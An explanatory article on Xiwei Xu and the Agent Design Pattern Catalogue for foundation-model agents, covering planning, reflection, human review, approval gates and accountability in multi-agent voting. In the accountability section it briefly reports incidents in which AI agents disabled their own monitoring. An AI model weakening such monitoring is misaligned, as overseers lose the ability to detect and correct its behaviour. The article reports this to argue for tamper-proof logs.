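# Xiwei Xu and the Agent Design Pattern Catalogue for Foundation-Model-Based Agents

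## From blockchain patterns to a catalogue for AI agents, 2016 to 2024

The *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024) is a software engineering paper describing 18 reusable designs for software agents built on large AI models. Liu, Lo, Lu, Zhu, Zhao, Xu, Harrer and Whittle wrote it at Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They released a preprint in May 2024 and revised it that November. The *Journal of Systems and Software* then published the paper in an issue dated 2025, according to CSIRO's staff page *Dr Sherry Xu*. An engineer planning an agent can look up a problem, such as users who don't fully state what they want, and find designs that other teams have used for it, with the benefits and drawbacks of each.

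A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on massive, broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. In 2023 people mostly used these models one prompt at a time. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Towards Responsible Generative AI* that this makes complex work slow and prone to error, because the user has to supply every step. An agent is software that uses a foundation model to work out goals and plans and act on them, so the user need only state a broad aim. If the aim is to plan a conference trip, an agent would split it into tasks (dates, flights, a hotel near the venue), choose a tool for each and carry them out. The early examples the Data61 group had in mind were Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two open-source programs from 2023.

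An architectural pattern is a reusable solution to a problem that recurs in a given context of software design. Software architects write patterns to a fixed template that covers context, problem, forces, solution and consequences. In a pattern for a news website, for example, the context is a front page that a server assembles from a database and thousands of people open every minute. The problem is that the server repeats the same slow work for each visit. The forces are the competing demands that make the problem hard: readers want the page at once, editors want corrections to appear immediately, and the owner wants low server costs. The solution, called caching, is to keep a finished copy of the page for one minute and send it to everyone who asks in that time. The consequences are that the page loads quickly and costs less to serve, but readers occasionally see a headline that editors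 have already corrected. A newspaper can accept that drawback, but an architect at a stock exchange would know from the consequences not to use the pattern.

### Patterns for blockchain

Xiwei Xu, who also goes by Sherry Xu, learned to write patterns for blockchain before she wrote them for AI agents. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, in which a chain of cryptographic fingerprints makes past entries practically impossible to alter. Xu has worked on blockchain since 2015, according to a biographical note by Xu and Weber, and in 2019 she and two co-authors published a book on the architecture of blockchain applications. Her best-known paper, "The Blockchain as a Software Connector", written with six colleagues in 2016, treats the blockchain as one part of a larger software system, with strengths and weaknesses that an architect has to weigh like those of any other part.

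That paper won an award in 2026 as the most influential from the 2016 edition of ICSA, a leading conference on software architecture. Under the rules in ICSA's *Most Influential Papers*, three committee members from industry vote on the industrial impact of the five most-cited papers. In 2025, according to TUM's *Two Test of Time Awards Ingo Weber*, Xu shared another prize for a 2016 paper on using a blockchain to run business processes among companies that do not trust one another. Both awards are good evidence of her standing in blockchain architecture, but they have no bearing on whether the later designs for AI agents work.

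An architect who treats a blockchain as a component has to work out how to connect it to the rest of the system. *A Pattern Collection for Blockchain-based Applications* (Xu, Pautasso and colleagues, 2018) presents patterns for this in four groups, covering the outside world, data, security and the structure of contracts. The later version, *An Extended Pattern Collection for Blockchain-based Applications* (Xu, Pautasso and colleagues, 2025), adds a group on how users interact with such applications and has 19 patterns in total.

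The centralized oracle, the first pattern in the extended collection, illustrates what a fully written pattern contains. Its problem is that smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, can read only what is already there. A contract in a parcel-tracking application, for example, cannot find out where the parcel is. Two forces conflict, since the closed environment keeps the blockchain secure but the application needs outside information. The solution is a trusted outside party, the oracle, which checks the external fact and writes it to the blockchain under its own digital signature. The computers that validate transactions can then confirm who supplied the fact, but not whether it is true. Xu and colleagues list this as a drawback, along with the risk that one failed oracle stops the whole process. They also name three known uses, or existing systems they count as instances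 of the pattern: an oracle for Bitcoin, the oracle service Provable, and the Corda platform.

The next pattern in the collection, decentralized oracles, addresses the weakness of this one by replacing the single trusted party with several, which can vote on the fact. The cost rises with the number of parties, so an architect can weigh reliability against expense and choose between the two patterns according to what is at stake. The agent catalogue also includes voting, with AI agents as the voters, and uses the same template of context, problem, forces, solution, consequences and known uses.

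By then the team at Data61 regularly wrote patterns. CSIRO's *Blockchain Application Architecture Design* dates the team's work on the subject to 2017 and lists Xu as one of two contacts. The publications in CSIRO's *Resources* include patterns for payments, moving data between blockchains and digital identity, as well as a model to help architects choose among patterns. Yue Liu was first author of the identity patterns in 2020, with Xu and Lu among the co-authors, and was later first author of the agent catalogue.

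### From ethics principles to an architecture for agents

The group's move into AI began with a criticism of ethics guidelines. By 2022 governments and companies had published many lists of AI principles, which largely agreed with one another. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) objected that such lists leave practitioners with "nothing much beyond truisms". An engineer told to respect human-centred values still does not know what to build or monitor. Researchers had concentrated on algorithms for the few principles that can be expressed mathematically, such as fairness and privacy, although harm can arise in any part of a system, including the parts without AI. Lu, Zhu and colleagues thought patterns could fill the gap between principles and algorithms.

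"Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue" was first released in 2022, revised in September 2023 and published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2024. Xu is the third of its six authors. The paper groups its patterns into those for governance, the development process and the product. One governance pattern is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets a company try an AI product on the real market under relaxed rules, for a limited time and on a small scale. Its drawbacks include the extra cost of applying and the risk that a product that behaves well in a small trial may not do so in wide use.

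The authors looked for patterns in 205 academic items and 69 items of grey literature, material that companies, governments and other practitioners publish outside scientific journals and books. They turned practices in this literature directly into patterns. For example, several papers described using federated learning, a way of training a model without collecting everyone's data in one place, to protect privacy, so the authors recorded "federated learner" as a product pattern. This is a reasonable way to name a practice, and the group used much the same method for agents.

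The immediate forerunner of the agent catalogue was a reference architecture, a general template that engineers can adapt to design a particular system. Lu, Zhu, Xu, Xing, Harrer and Whittle released it in November 2023, and all but Xing later co-wrote the catalogue. The architecture divides an agent into parts that gather context and form prompts, store memories, make plans and carry them out, and it surrounds these parts with optional safeguards. Lu and colleagues based it on a review of 57 studies and their experience designing two systems, an agent for scientific discovery and an assistant for responsible AI.

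They tested the architecture by matching its components to parts of two existing systems built by other people: MetaGPT, in which several agents share the work of a software team, and HuggingGPT, which passes tasks to specialised AI models. The test showed that the architecture was broad enough to describe both. They did not build a new agent from it for the test, or compare an agent that followed it with one that did not.

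CSIRO now describes Xu as a principal research scientist working on software architecture, AI engineering, agentic systems and context engineering (collecting and arranging the information that a model works from). She has also co-written architectural patterns for quantum AI systems, extending the method to a third technology. Her contribution to the agent catalogue is harder to determine, since she is sixth of the eight authors and the November 2024 text doesn't list individual contributions. Her earlier papers make it plausible that she shaped the approach, but they are not grounds for crediting her with any single pattern.

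### How the authors compiled the catalogue

The catalogue is based on a systematic literature review, in which researchers fix their search terms and selection rules in advance so that others can follow what they did. For the architecture, the group had searched for work on foundation models and agents, followed the references in what they found ("snowballing") and discarded studies of poor quality, which left the 57 studies. The *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* takes its patterns from this pool. The group then searched grey literature and the documentation of commercial and open-source products for further known uses.

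A review like this can establish that a design recurs. If several teams have each had one agent check another agent's plan, the arrangement is a real practice, and engineers benefit from having a name for it and a list of its usual drawbacks. A count of known uses cannot show whether the checking improved the plans, because teams copy one another and companies document the features they sell far more readily than the ones they tried and dropped. The search probably added to this bias by starting from patterns the authors had already identified and looking for examples of them. Such a search would find little evidence of a design that several companies had tried and abandoned without publicity.

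CSIRO warns readers of its blockchain patterns that the known examples are not necessarily the best implementations of a pattern, or better than others it does not list. In the agent catalogue, the group concedes that most of the benefits it describes have yet to be quantified. Claims of better accuracy or explainability are therefore best read as informed expectations, drawn from studies that used particular models on particular tasks. The review was complete by the end of 2023, when the systems under discussion were far weaker than the agents of 2026, so drawbacks such as the cost of calling a model many times may matter more or less now.

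### The 18 patterns

The Agent Design Pattern Catalogue is meant to address four difficulties. Agents often fail to understand or complete complex tasks, and their foundation models can hallucinate, producing fluent but false statements, so an error at one step can spoil later ones. Users give agents vague goals and little context. The reasoning that leads from a request to an action is opaque, so it is hard to judge whether to trust the result. Accountability is hard to assign because an outcome may depend on the agent's owner, the provider of the foundation model and the suppliers of outside tools or other agents, and it is harder still to assign when an agent can delegate work or create new agents to do it.

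| Purpose | Pattern | The design in one line |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Passive goal creator | Takes the goal from what the user states in a dialogue |
| | Proactive goal creator | Also infers the goal from context, such as the user's screen, clicks or gestures |
| Prompts and knowledge | Prompt/response optimiser | Reworks prompts and responses to fit the required content and format |
| | Retrieval-augmented generation | Fetches outside information for the model to use in its answer |
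| Querying the model | One-shot model querying | Obtains every step of a plan from a single call to the model |
| | Incremental model querying | Calls the model again at each step of the plan |
| Planning | Single-path plan generator | Gives each step exactly one next step |
| | Multi-path plan generator | Offers several possible next steps at each point |
| Reflection | Self-reflection | The agent reviews and revises its own plan and reasoning |
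| | Cross-reflection | A different agent or model does the reviewing |
| | Human reflection | A user or expert reviews the plan until that person approves it |
| Cooperation | Voting-based cooperation | Several agents give opinions and settle the matter by vote |
| | Role-based cooperation | Agents take different roles and decide according to them |
| | Debate-based cooperation | Agents criticise one another's answers until they agree |
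| Safeguards, tools and testing | Multimodal guardrails | Checks on the text, images and other data that enter and leave the model |
| | Tool/agent registry | A directory from which to choose tools and other agents |
| | Agent adapter | An interface that connects the agent to external tools |
| | Agent evaluator | Tests of the agent against chosen requirements and measures |

The *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* had 16 patterns in May 2024 and 18 in the November revision. The two additions were probably the agent adapter and the agent evaluator, since the other 16 all have counterparts in the 2023 reference architecture, most under the same name. The architecture's "prompt/response generator" became an optimiser, and its several types of guardrails became a single pattern.

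Three parts of the architecture that Lu and colleagues had proposed have no entry of their own among the 18 patterns: a "black box recorder" that stores every component's inputs, outputs and intermediate data as evidence, a risk assessor that runs continuously, and an explainer that sets out the agent's limits and the reasons for its outputs. Yet tangled accountability and opaque reasoning are two of the four difficulties the catalogue was meant to address.

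## How the catalogue handles goals, plans, reflection and human review

Suppose an employee in Sydney asks an agent to arrange her trip to the Melbourne office next month for under $1,500. The agent doesn't know the dates, whether she minds a 6 a.m. flight, or whether the limit includes meals. The *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* includes a decision model, a diagram that helps architects choose among the 18 patterns when designing an agent for requests like this. Some patterns are alternatives, such as the two ways of working out a goal, and others can be combined, such as the three kinds of reflection. The diagram marks strengths in green and trade-offs in orange. It doesn't set an order for the choices, but the agent in this example needs a goal before it can plan the trip.

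### Working out the goal

With a passive goal creator, the agent takes the goal from what the employee writes in a dialogue and adds relevant material from its memory, such as earlier conversations. If she asked for an aisle seat in March, the agent can look for one again. The pattern is quick and easy to use, but people differ in how well they explain themselves, and an ambiguous request makes all the later reasoning less certain.

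A proactive goal creator also collects information that she hasn't typed. It can take screenshots or watch her gestures through a camera. A screenshot of her open calendar, for example, might show that the meeting runs from Tuesday to Thursday. The authors expect this to produce a more complete goal and to help disabled people who find a dialogue hard to use. They advise designers to notify users about the capture, but with few false alarms, to avoid needless interruptions.

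The only drawback they list is overhead from the extra tools and communication. They don't list privacy, which is strange for a pattern that relies on cameras and screenshots. The same calendar may show a medical appointment, and telling someone about a screenshot is not the same as asking permission to take it. For a trip with three or four unknowns, asking her adds less overhead and is less intrusive.

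### Making a plan

In one-shot model querying, the agent calls the foundation model once and gets back the whole plan. This saves time, and it also saves money because commercial providers charge for use. But a single answer may oversimplify a complex task and reveal little of the reasoning, and everything the model needs must fit into one prompt. If the task is to plan a trip, for example, the model can't use current fares unless they are in the prompt.

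Incremental model querying calls the model again at each step. For example, the agent can look up fares, pass them to the model, and then choose a hotel that fits the remaining budget. The authors expect this to make the reasoning more reliable and easier for users to follow, but also slower and more expensive.

Reasoning models have blurred this distinction, because they can work through many intermediate steps in one call before they answer. Repeated calls are also not enough by themselves to produce a correct plan. In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English. For each task, the agent had to look up transport, hotels and attractions, then write a minute-by-minute schedule with itemised costs, using up to 400 tool calls. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced a completely correct plan in 35.0% of cases with reasoning set to high, and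 in 0.4% with reasoning off. Newer models have since replaced those tested in January 2026, so the gap between the two settings is more informative than either score.

The architect also has to decide how many options the plan should offer at each step. A single-path plan generator gives each step exactly one successor, such as booking a particular hotel after a particular flight. The catalogue's example is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning one step after another. A single-path plan is efficient and coherent, but leaves little room for the employee's preferences. A multi-path plan generator offers several choices at each step, as in Tree-of-Thoughts, where a model explores different lines of reasoning as branches. The employee could see three flights, choose one, and then see three hotels. This suits her preferences better, but she and the agent have to communicate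 more.

The amount of extra work depends on whether the agent keeps the options she doesn't choose. For example, a plan might have five steps (flight out, hotel, airport transfer, flight home, insurance) with three options each. If the agent drops the other options each time she picks one, she sees 5 × 3 = 15 options in total. If it keeps every branch, there are 3⁵ = 243 complete plans, which is too many for her to read, so the agent would need some rule for ranking them.

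Choosing one step at a time is easier for her, but it works badly with a limit that covers the whole trip. If she picks a $350 flight and three nights in a $300 hotel, she has $250 left. If the cheapest flight home costs $280, she has to change an earlier choice. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports that budget limits caused 45% of failures on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, for an agent that reasons and acts one step at a time. Departure and return days typically used 40–50% of the money, so dividing the budget equally among the days doesn't work either. For the Melbourne trip, it would be better to keep the branches and have an ordinary program calculate the 243 totals, which takes a fraction of a second once the agent has the prices.

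### Whether agents follow their plans

Agents often don't carry out their plans step by step, although the catalogue treats a finished plan as something the agent then follows that way. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four benchmarks covering web browsing, programming and simulated household tasks. In one condition, the model wrote a plan and had the text available while acting. In another, a separate program controlled execution, for example by handing out one subgoal at a time.

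When the plan existed only as text, agents carried out its steps in the declared order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Agents generally kept to the order less often when plans were longer. These rates are rough because the automatic check agreed only modestly with two human annotators, who agreed no better with each other.

The success rates are more useful to an architect. On the household tasks, the model DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 44% of the time without an explicit plan, 48% with the plan as text, and 84% when a program enforced a hierarchy of subgoals. It reached 92% when the program executed several candidate plans and kept the best result. This works in a simulation, but an agent that arranges travel can't buy several sets of tickets to compare the trips. Enforcing subgoals helped much less on programming tasks, where the success rate rose from 36% with the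 plan as text to 44%.

The best kind of plan varied with the task and the model, so the catalogue rightly presents alternatives without ranking them. An architect still has to try them on her own tasks, because the green and orange labels don't show which one will work.

### Self-reflection and cross-reflection

Self-reflection starts when the user tells the agent to review its plan. The agent checks its reasoning for a wrong intermediate result that misled later steps. It then corrects the reasoning, writes a new plan, and can save what it learned in memory. In the Melbourne example, it might notice that it had priced the hotel for two nights instead of three. The authors consider this the fastest kind of reflection because the agent doesn't have to communicate with anyone else. Its weakness, which they acknowledge, is that the result depends on how well the agent can judge its own work.

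In cross-reflection, the agent sends its plan and reasoning log to another agent or model, which suggests changes. This can continue until the reviewer confirms the plan. The reviewer might specialise in the employer's travel rules, and developers could replace it without disturbing the rest of the system. The drawbacks include the price of the extra calls, the possibility that the reviewer is wrong, and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible if its advice causes harm.

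The catalogue confuses reflection with self-consistency, a technique in which a model answers the same question several times and the system keeps the most common answer. It cites self-consistency under the single-path plan generator and again as an example of self-reflection. But self-consistency involves no critique. If four out of five answers recommend the same hotel, the system picks that hotel without examining why the fifth answer differed. If the model makes the same mistake every time, such as leaving out a booking fee, the answers agree but the total is wrong. An architect who wants the plan reviewed therefore needs more than a vote among samples.

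The evidence on self-correction has changed since the catalogue was compiled. In 2024 Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not reliably correct themselves without outside feedback, a finding that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) still uses as a design rule. Later work is more favourable. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues planted errors in models' written reasoning on mathematical problems and let the models continue. A range of open-weight models corrected the errors within the same answer, including some with no special training in long reasoning. This only partly supports self-reflection, because a planted error may be easier to spot than one that follows from the model's own misunderstanding.

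*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compares several self-correction methods on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. The methods could raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but reasoning models gained little from them and took much longer. Those models probably already do some of this checking before they answer. An extra round of self-reflection is therefore a poor default for agents built on reasoning models.

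Outside feedback is still the safer choice for the trip. A calculator can add up the costs, and a query to the airline can confirm whether the seat exists. Huang and Zhou recommend checking with tools like these, but the self-reflection pattern doesn't require it. Even Reflexion, the first system the catalogue lists as a known use of self-reflection, bases its feedback partly on whether an attempt succeeded. An agent reviewing a travel plan that hasn't been used yet doesn't have that information.

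Reading a plan may also reveal little about whether an agent will succeed. Oota and colleagues had an AI model grade plans from 0 to 3. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 48% of the time when it merely had the plan as text, and 64% when a program made it execute and update the plan one step at a time. Its plans averaged 2.84 in both conditions. Within each condition, grades barely correlated with success (0.18 at most). Most of the plans got good grades, so the result doesn't show that bad plans are harmless, but it does suggest that improving an already reasonable plan helps less than controlling how the agent executes it.

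### Review by a person

In human reflection, the agent shows its plan and the log of its reasoning to the user or an expert. The reviewer suggests changes and the agent revises the plan, repeating until the reviewer approves. The employee could reject the 6 a.m. flight, or a travel manager could point out that the company has a cheaper rate at another hotel. According to the catalogue, this should produce plans that fit people's preferences better and that people can contest, but reviewers may give vague or skewed feedback, and each round may cost money.

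The approval comes before execution. If the $350 flight costs $480 by the time the agent tries to buy it, the employee's earlier approval doesn't settle whether the agent should go ahead. The pattern doesn't include approval of individual actions, a way to stop the agent once it has started, or a way to undo what it has done. Elsewhere the authors mention that people can refine a plan during execution and give feedback while the agent queries the model, but they don't describe controls for this that an architect could build.

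An experiment with a similar trip shows why this matters. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. One task was a trip to Japan with a limit on nightly hotel prices. The agent's plan was correct, but when carrying it out, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

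| What people could review | Japan trips with a correct result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| The plan only | 3% |
| The actions only | 23% |
| The plan and the actions | 22% |

Reviewing the plan helped when the plan contained the error. In a currency task, the agent had combined two transactions into one step, and nobody got a correct result without editing the plan. Of those who could edit it, 10% to 13% got a correct result. But people were poor at recognising flawed plans. In the groups that could not edit, 79% to 97% trusted them, depending on the task. When the plan was already correct, people who could edit it made it slightly worse on average. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards, so its error rate is out of date, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at spotting a plausible but flawed plan.

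Huang and Zhou's Approval Gate pattern covers the stage that human reflection leaves out. The gate checks every action before the agent performs it. Its rules block some actions, allow low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person. The designer classifies actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do. On the Melbourne trip, the gate could block payments to unknown sellers, allow searches for flights, and ask the employee before the agent buys a non-refundable ticket. The gate can't undo a purchase either, but it lets her decide just before the money leaves her account.

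The reason not to ask users about everything is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its requests to perform a single action. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

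Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so people may be more careful in real work. The decline during a session is still a good reason to ask rarely. The 39% figure is mildly encouraging for human reflection because it suggests that people engage with plans, though it doesn't show that they reject the right ones.

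Human review also depends on what the reviewer sees. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent from Microsoft that lets users edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Twelve people used it for tasks that included comparing the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets. Ten of the twelve answers on that task were wrong. In six cases the agent had guessed a child's price it couldn't find, and only three of those six users noticed.

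The researchers then tried other ways to display the agent's work. With a flowchart of its steps, people recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%, although the tasks differed and only twelve people took part. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. In a later test with twelve people, an improved display of requirements and assumptions helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. They were also more confident when they missed an error.

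This is a problem for human reflection, because a plan and a log of reasoning tend to make a process look reasonable. The employee would probably do better with a short list: total under $1,500 with taxes, three nights, no checked bag assumed.

Good review also takes time and skill. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. The defective code passed the visible checks, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

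Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, and beginners fixed 17%. The groups had only seven and six people, respectively, but the difference supports the catalogue's suggestion that an expert can review the plan in place of the user. Even the advanced group left 43% of the defects unfixed, so an architect should expect skilled reviewers to miss many defects.

Some limits work even when nobody is paying attention. Huang and Zhou recommend nested restrictions on what an agent can do, including caps on spending, in case it causes damage despite the approvals. For the Melbourne trip, the employer could give the agent a payment card with a $1,500 limit, which would prevent it from overspending but not from booking the wrong week.

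## What the catalogue offers for accountability

A spending cap limits what an agent's mistake can cost, but somebody still has to answer for it. According to the *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, responsibility can become "intertwined among multiple entities" once agents delegate work.

Suppose a clinic uses agents to manage appointments. It bought the system from a software company, which builds on a second company's foundation model and rents a third company's agent to check referral letters. One agent notices that a patient has two scans booked and suggests cancelling one as a duplicate. Five other agents vote 3 to 2 to cancel it. But the cancelled scan was meant to check a spot on her lung, and her doctors find the tumour four months late.

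*Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) divides accountability into three criteria. Responsibility means establishing who has to answer to whom. Auditability means people can check a decision and its results against evidence. Redressability means there is a way to put things right or compensate the person harmed. Three of the paper's six authors later co-wrote the agent catalogue.

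### Recorded votes and assigned roles

In voting-based cooperation, the first agent drafts an answer and acts as coordinator. It presents suggested changes as options, the other agents vote, and the coordinator revises its answer according to the result. The voting system records the procedure and the outcome. Each agent also needs a verified identity, so people can trace a vote to the agent that cast it. The authors suggest that designers could run the vote through a smart contract on a blockchain, which would make the record very hard to alter.

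In role-based cooperation, each agent has a particular job. A planner divides the goal into tasks, an assigner distributes them, and workers carry them out. If no existing agent can do a task, a creator makes a new one. The authors expect clear duties to make accountability easier. If the rented agent's job was to read referral letters and it never opened the one for the second scan, an investigator would know where the process failed.

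The record would also have to show which agent filled each role. The authors count it as an advantage that one agent can replace another in the same role, so the clinic would have to know which agent was checking letters that afternoon. New agents are a harder problem. The creator is supposed to give each one clear objectives and initial guidance. If that guidance was wrong, the new agent may have done what it was told, and the pattern has no rule for tracing responsibility back to the creator or the people who configured it.

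### Recorders and component registers

An investigator also needs to know what information the agents had when they voted. The authors recommend two designs for this from their earlier work on responsible AI, though neither is among the 18 patterns. One is the "black box" recorder of inputs and outputs, which the group's 2023 architecture also included. In the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue, Lu and colleagues describe a fuller version that also records the system's internal state, the operator's behaviour and the effects of both, with times and locations. Designers have to decide what to record and where to keep it. At the clinic, a useful recording would include the referral letter, so the log would contain medical data that needs protection.

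The other design is a bill of materials registry, which lists each component's version, supplier and dependencies. The clinic might learn from it that four of the five voters ran on the same model and that the supplier had updated that model two days earlier. The registry is only useful if someone keeps it up to date, which takes more work as the system grows.

Lu and colleagues also describe a "global-view auditor", a component that compares records from several AI systems to find conflicts. For example, the rented agent's log might show no referral letter, while the clinic's log shows one arriving at 9:04. This design doesn't appear in the agent catalogue, although it would suit a system whose agents come from different companies.

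A log helps only if agents cannot alter or disable it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents in which agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehaviour.

### What the 3 to 2 vote leaves open

Even with a complete and untouched log, the clinic could answer only some of the patient's questions.

| Question | Can the clinic answer it from the log? | What else it would need |
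|---|---|---|
| Which agents voted to cancel, and when? | Yes, if their identities are verified | Nothing |
| Why did they vote that way? | Partly | Tests that repeat the vote with changed inputs |
| Were the five votes independent? | No | The component register, and tests for shared errors |
| Which person or company must answer? | No | Contracts and the law |
| How does the patient get redress? | No | A complaints process, an insurer or a court |

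The log may include each agent's written reasons, but the model generates those too, and they may not be what led to the vote.

The authors expect a vote to be more reliable than a single agent because it combines the strengths of several. That works only if the voters tend to make different mistakes. If each of the five agents has a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. If they are copies that always agree, the majority will be right 60% of the time, and a 5 to 0 vote is no stronger evidence than one agent's answer.

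Real copies fall somewhere in between, because a model's answers vary partly at random. One of the catalogue's known uses of voting is a reason for caution. Yang and colleagues compared how humans and agents based on GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 voted on 24 urban projects, and the agents' choices were more uniform.

A list of votes is also a poor basis for dividing blame. If the agents vote 3 to 2 against a scan, any one of the three could have changed the result by voting the other way. If the vote is 4 to 1, none of the four could have changed it alone, even though the harm to the patient is the same.

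The authors warn that voting can centralise power, because some agents may gain most of the decision rights and compromise the vote. Designers can give every agent one vote or weight the votes by role. If one of the two dissenters had counted three times, the result would have been 4 to 3 against cancelling. Whoever set the weights therefore had more influence over the scan than most of the voters. The coordinator also has power, because it presents the options and revises the answer afterwards.

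*Distributed Trust Through the Lens of Software Architecture* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which Xu co-wrote, describes a similar problem with blockchains. A blockchain can reach agreement automatically, but people still have to decide which version of the code to run and who may change it. An inquiry at the clinic should likewise cover the people who chose the voters and the rules.

The catalogue lists complicated accountability as a drawback of cross-reflection but not of voting, although in voting, too, several agents advise on another agent's answer. A recorded vote makes it easier to see which agent gave which advice, but the clinic still has to decide how much each contribution mattered.

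### Debate compared with voting

In debate-based cooperation, each agent answers separately, then reads the other answers and revises its own. The agents keep revising for a set number of rounds or until they agree. The authors credit debate with explainability, because people can read the arguments and evidence, but don't list accountability as a benefit. That seems right, because if all five agents agree to cancel the scan after three rounds, an investigator has to work out which of them persuaded the others.

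The extra work might be worthwhile if debate led to better decisions. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this with five agents on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medical questions and common sense. They compared several forms of debate with a simple vote on the agents' first answers. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72% correct, the best form of debate 74%, and the vote 77%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%.

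Debate was sometimes slightly more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers, as on the medical questions with Qwen2.5-7B. On arithmetic with the same model, the vote was right 99% of the time, but accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the answers, and to 67% after three.

Choi and colleagues explain the overall result with a model of how agents revise their answers. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and adds one to that weight each time it sees the answer. Suppose all five agents start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, which gives each a 60% chance of answering correctly. In the next round, an agent reads five answers, including its own. On average three are right, so its weights become 6 and 4, and its chance of being right is still 60%. In a particular debate, it might see four right answers and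 rise to 70%, or only one and fall to 40%. These gains and losses balance out on average, which makes the process a martingale.

Agents in the model only count answers and don't consider the arguments for them. An agent that can recognise a good reason could do better. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones, but this requires some way to tell which answers are likely to be correct.

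Their main tests used small models and questions with known answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about decisions like the one at the clinic. Voting still accounted for most of the gain when they tried a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. The agents in each main test were copies of one model, yet the vote beat a single agent by 5 to 10 percentage points. So copies are worth consulting, though they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent voters.

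The method in *Hear Both Sides* (2026) combines voting with debate. Before each new round, every agent sees the most common answer from the previous round along with the other agents' responses. This is meant to help agents check the majority's answer and focus on their disagreements, especially when they run on smaller models that struggle to tell where the group agrees. The method would make the clinic's log harder to interpret. An investigator would need the agents' first answers as well as their final ones, because a final vote of 5 to 0 could result partly from agents seeing which answer had won an earlier vote 3 to 2.

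### Traceability and liability

Records and assigned duties leave many questions unanswered, but no serious inquiry can start without them. If they didn't exist, the patient might be unable to show that an agent cancelled her scan, rather than a receptionist or a faulty database, and each company could blame the others. A log and a component register give her evidence to take to a regulator or a court, and let engineers look for the fault before it harms someone else.

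But tracing a decision doesn't make anyone liable for it. The authors write that people can use the voting record to identify the "accountable agents", yet an agent has no money to pay compensation. Xia and colleagues warn that blaming the computer can hide the responsibility of the people behind it. They also describe companies that take credit for an AI system's successes and deny liability for its failures. The clinic's supplier could keep a perfect log and still have a contract that disclaims responsibility for missed scans.

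The Agent Design Pattern Catalogue acknowledges that accountability still needs proper measures for responsibility, auditability and redressability, and refers to 11 process measures from Xia and colleagues. An organisation answers most of them with yes or no. Five concern responsibility, such as whether the organisation has defined people's roles. Four concern auditability, including system logging. Only two concern redress: a process for reporting and responding to incidents, and built-in redundancy, or backup components. A clinic could meet all 11 without having settled who would compensate a harmed patient.

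The catalogue's patterns help more with auditability than with the other two criteria. Assigned roles also help with responsibility inside the system, but none of the 18 patterns gives an injured person a way to get compensation.

The paper's definition of an agent is part of the reason. It distinguishes AI that acts on behalf of someone else from AI that actively pursues a user's goals. The paper covers only the second kind and says the first needs thorough governance analysis. The clinic's agents are both, since they pursue a goal and cancel appointments in the clinic's name. Many of the hardest questions about accountability arise because an agent acts for somebody, who may then have to answer for what it did. A paper on software architecture can reasonably leave those questions to others, but its claims about accountability are then best read as claims about traceability.

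Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, try to connect the two. They present 46 patterns and base the ones for groups of agents and people on an ISO standard for describing business systems. Every role, whether a person or an AI agent fills it, can hold three kinds of token: burdens (obligations), permits (permissions) and embargoes (prohibitions). An agent can pass an obligation to another agent, and the system records the transfer. The first agent cannot pass on its intent, because the recipient has to form its own goal and plan. Legal responsibility stays with the people or organisations the agents act for.

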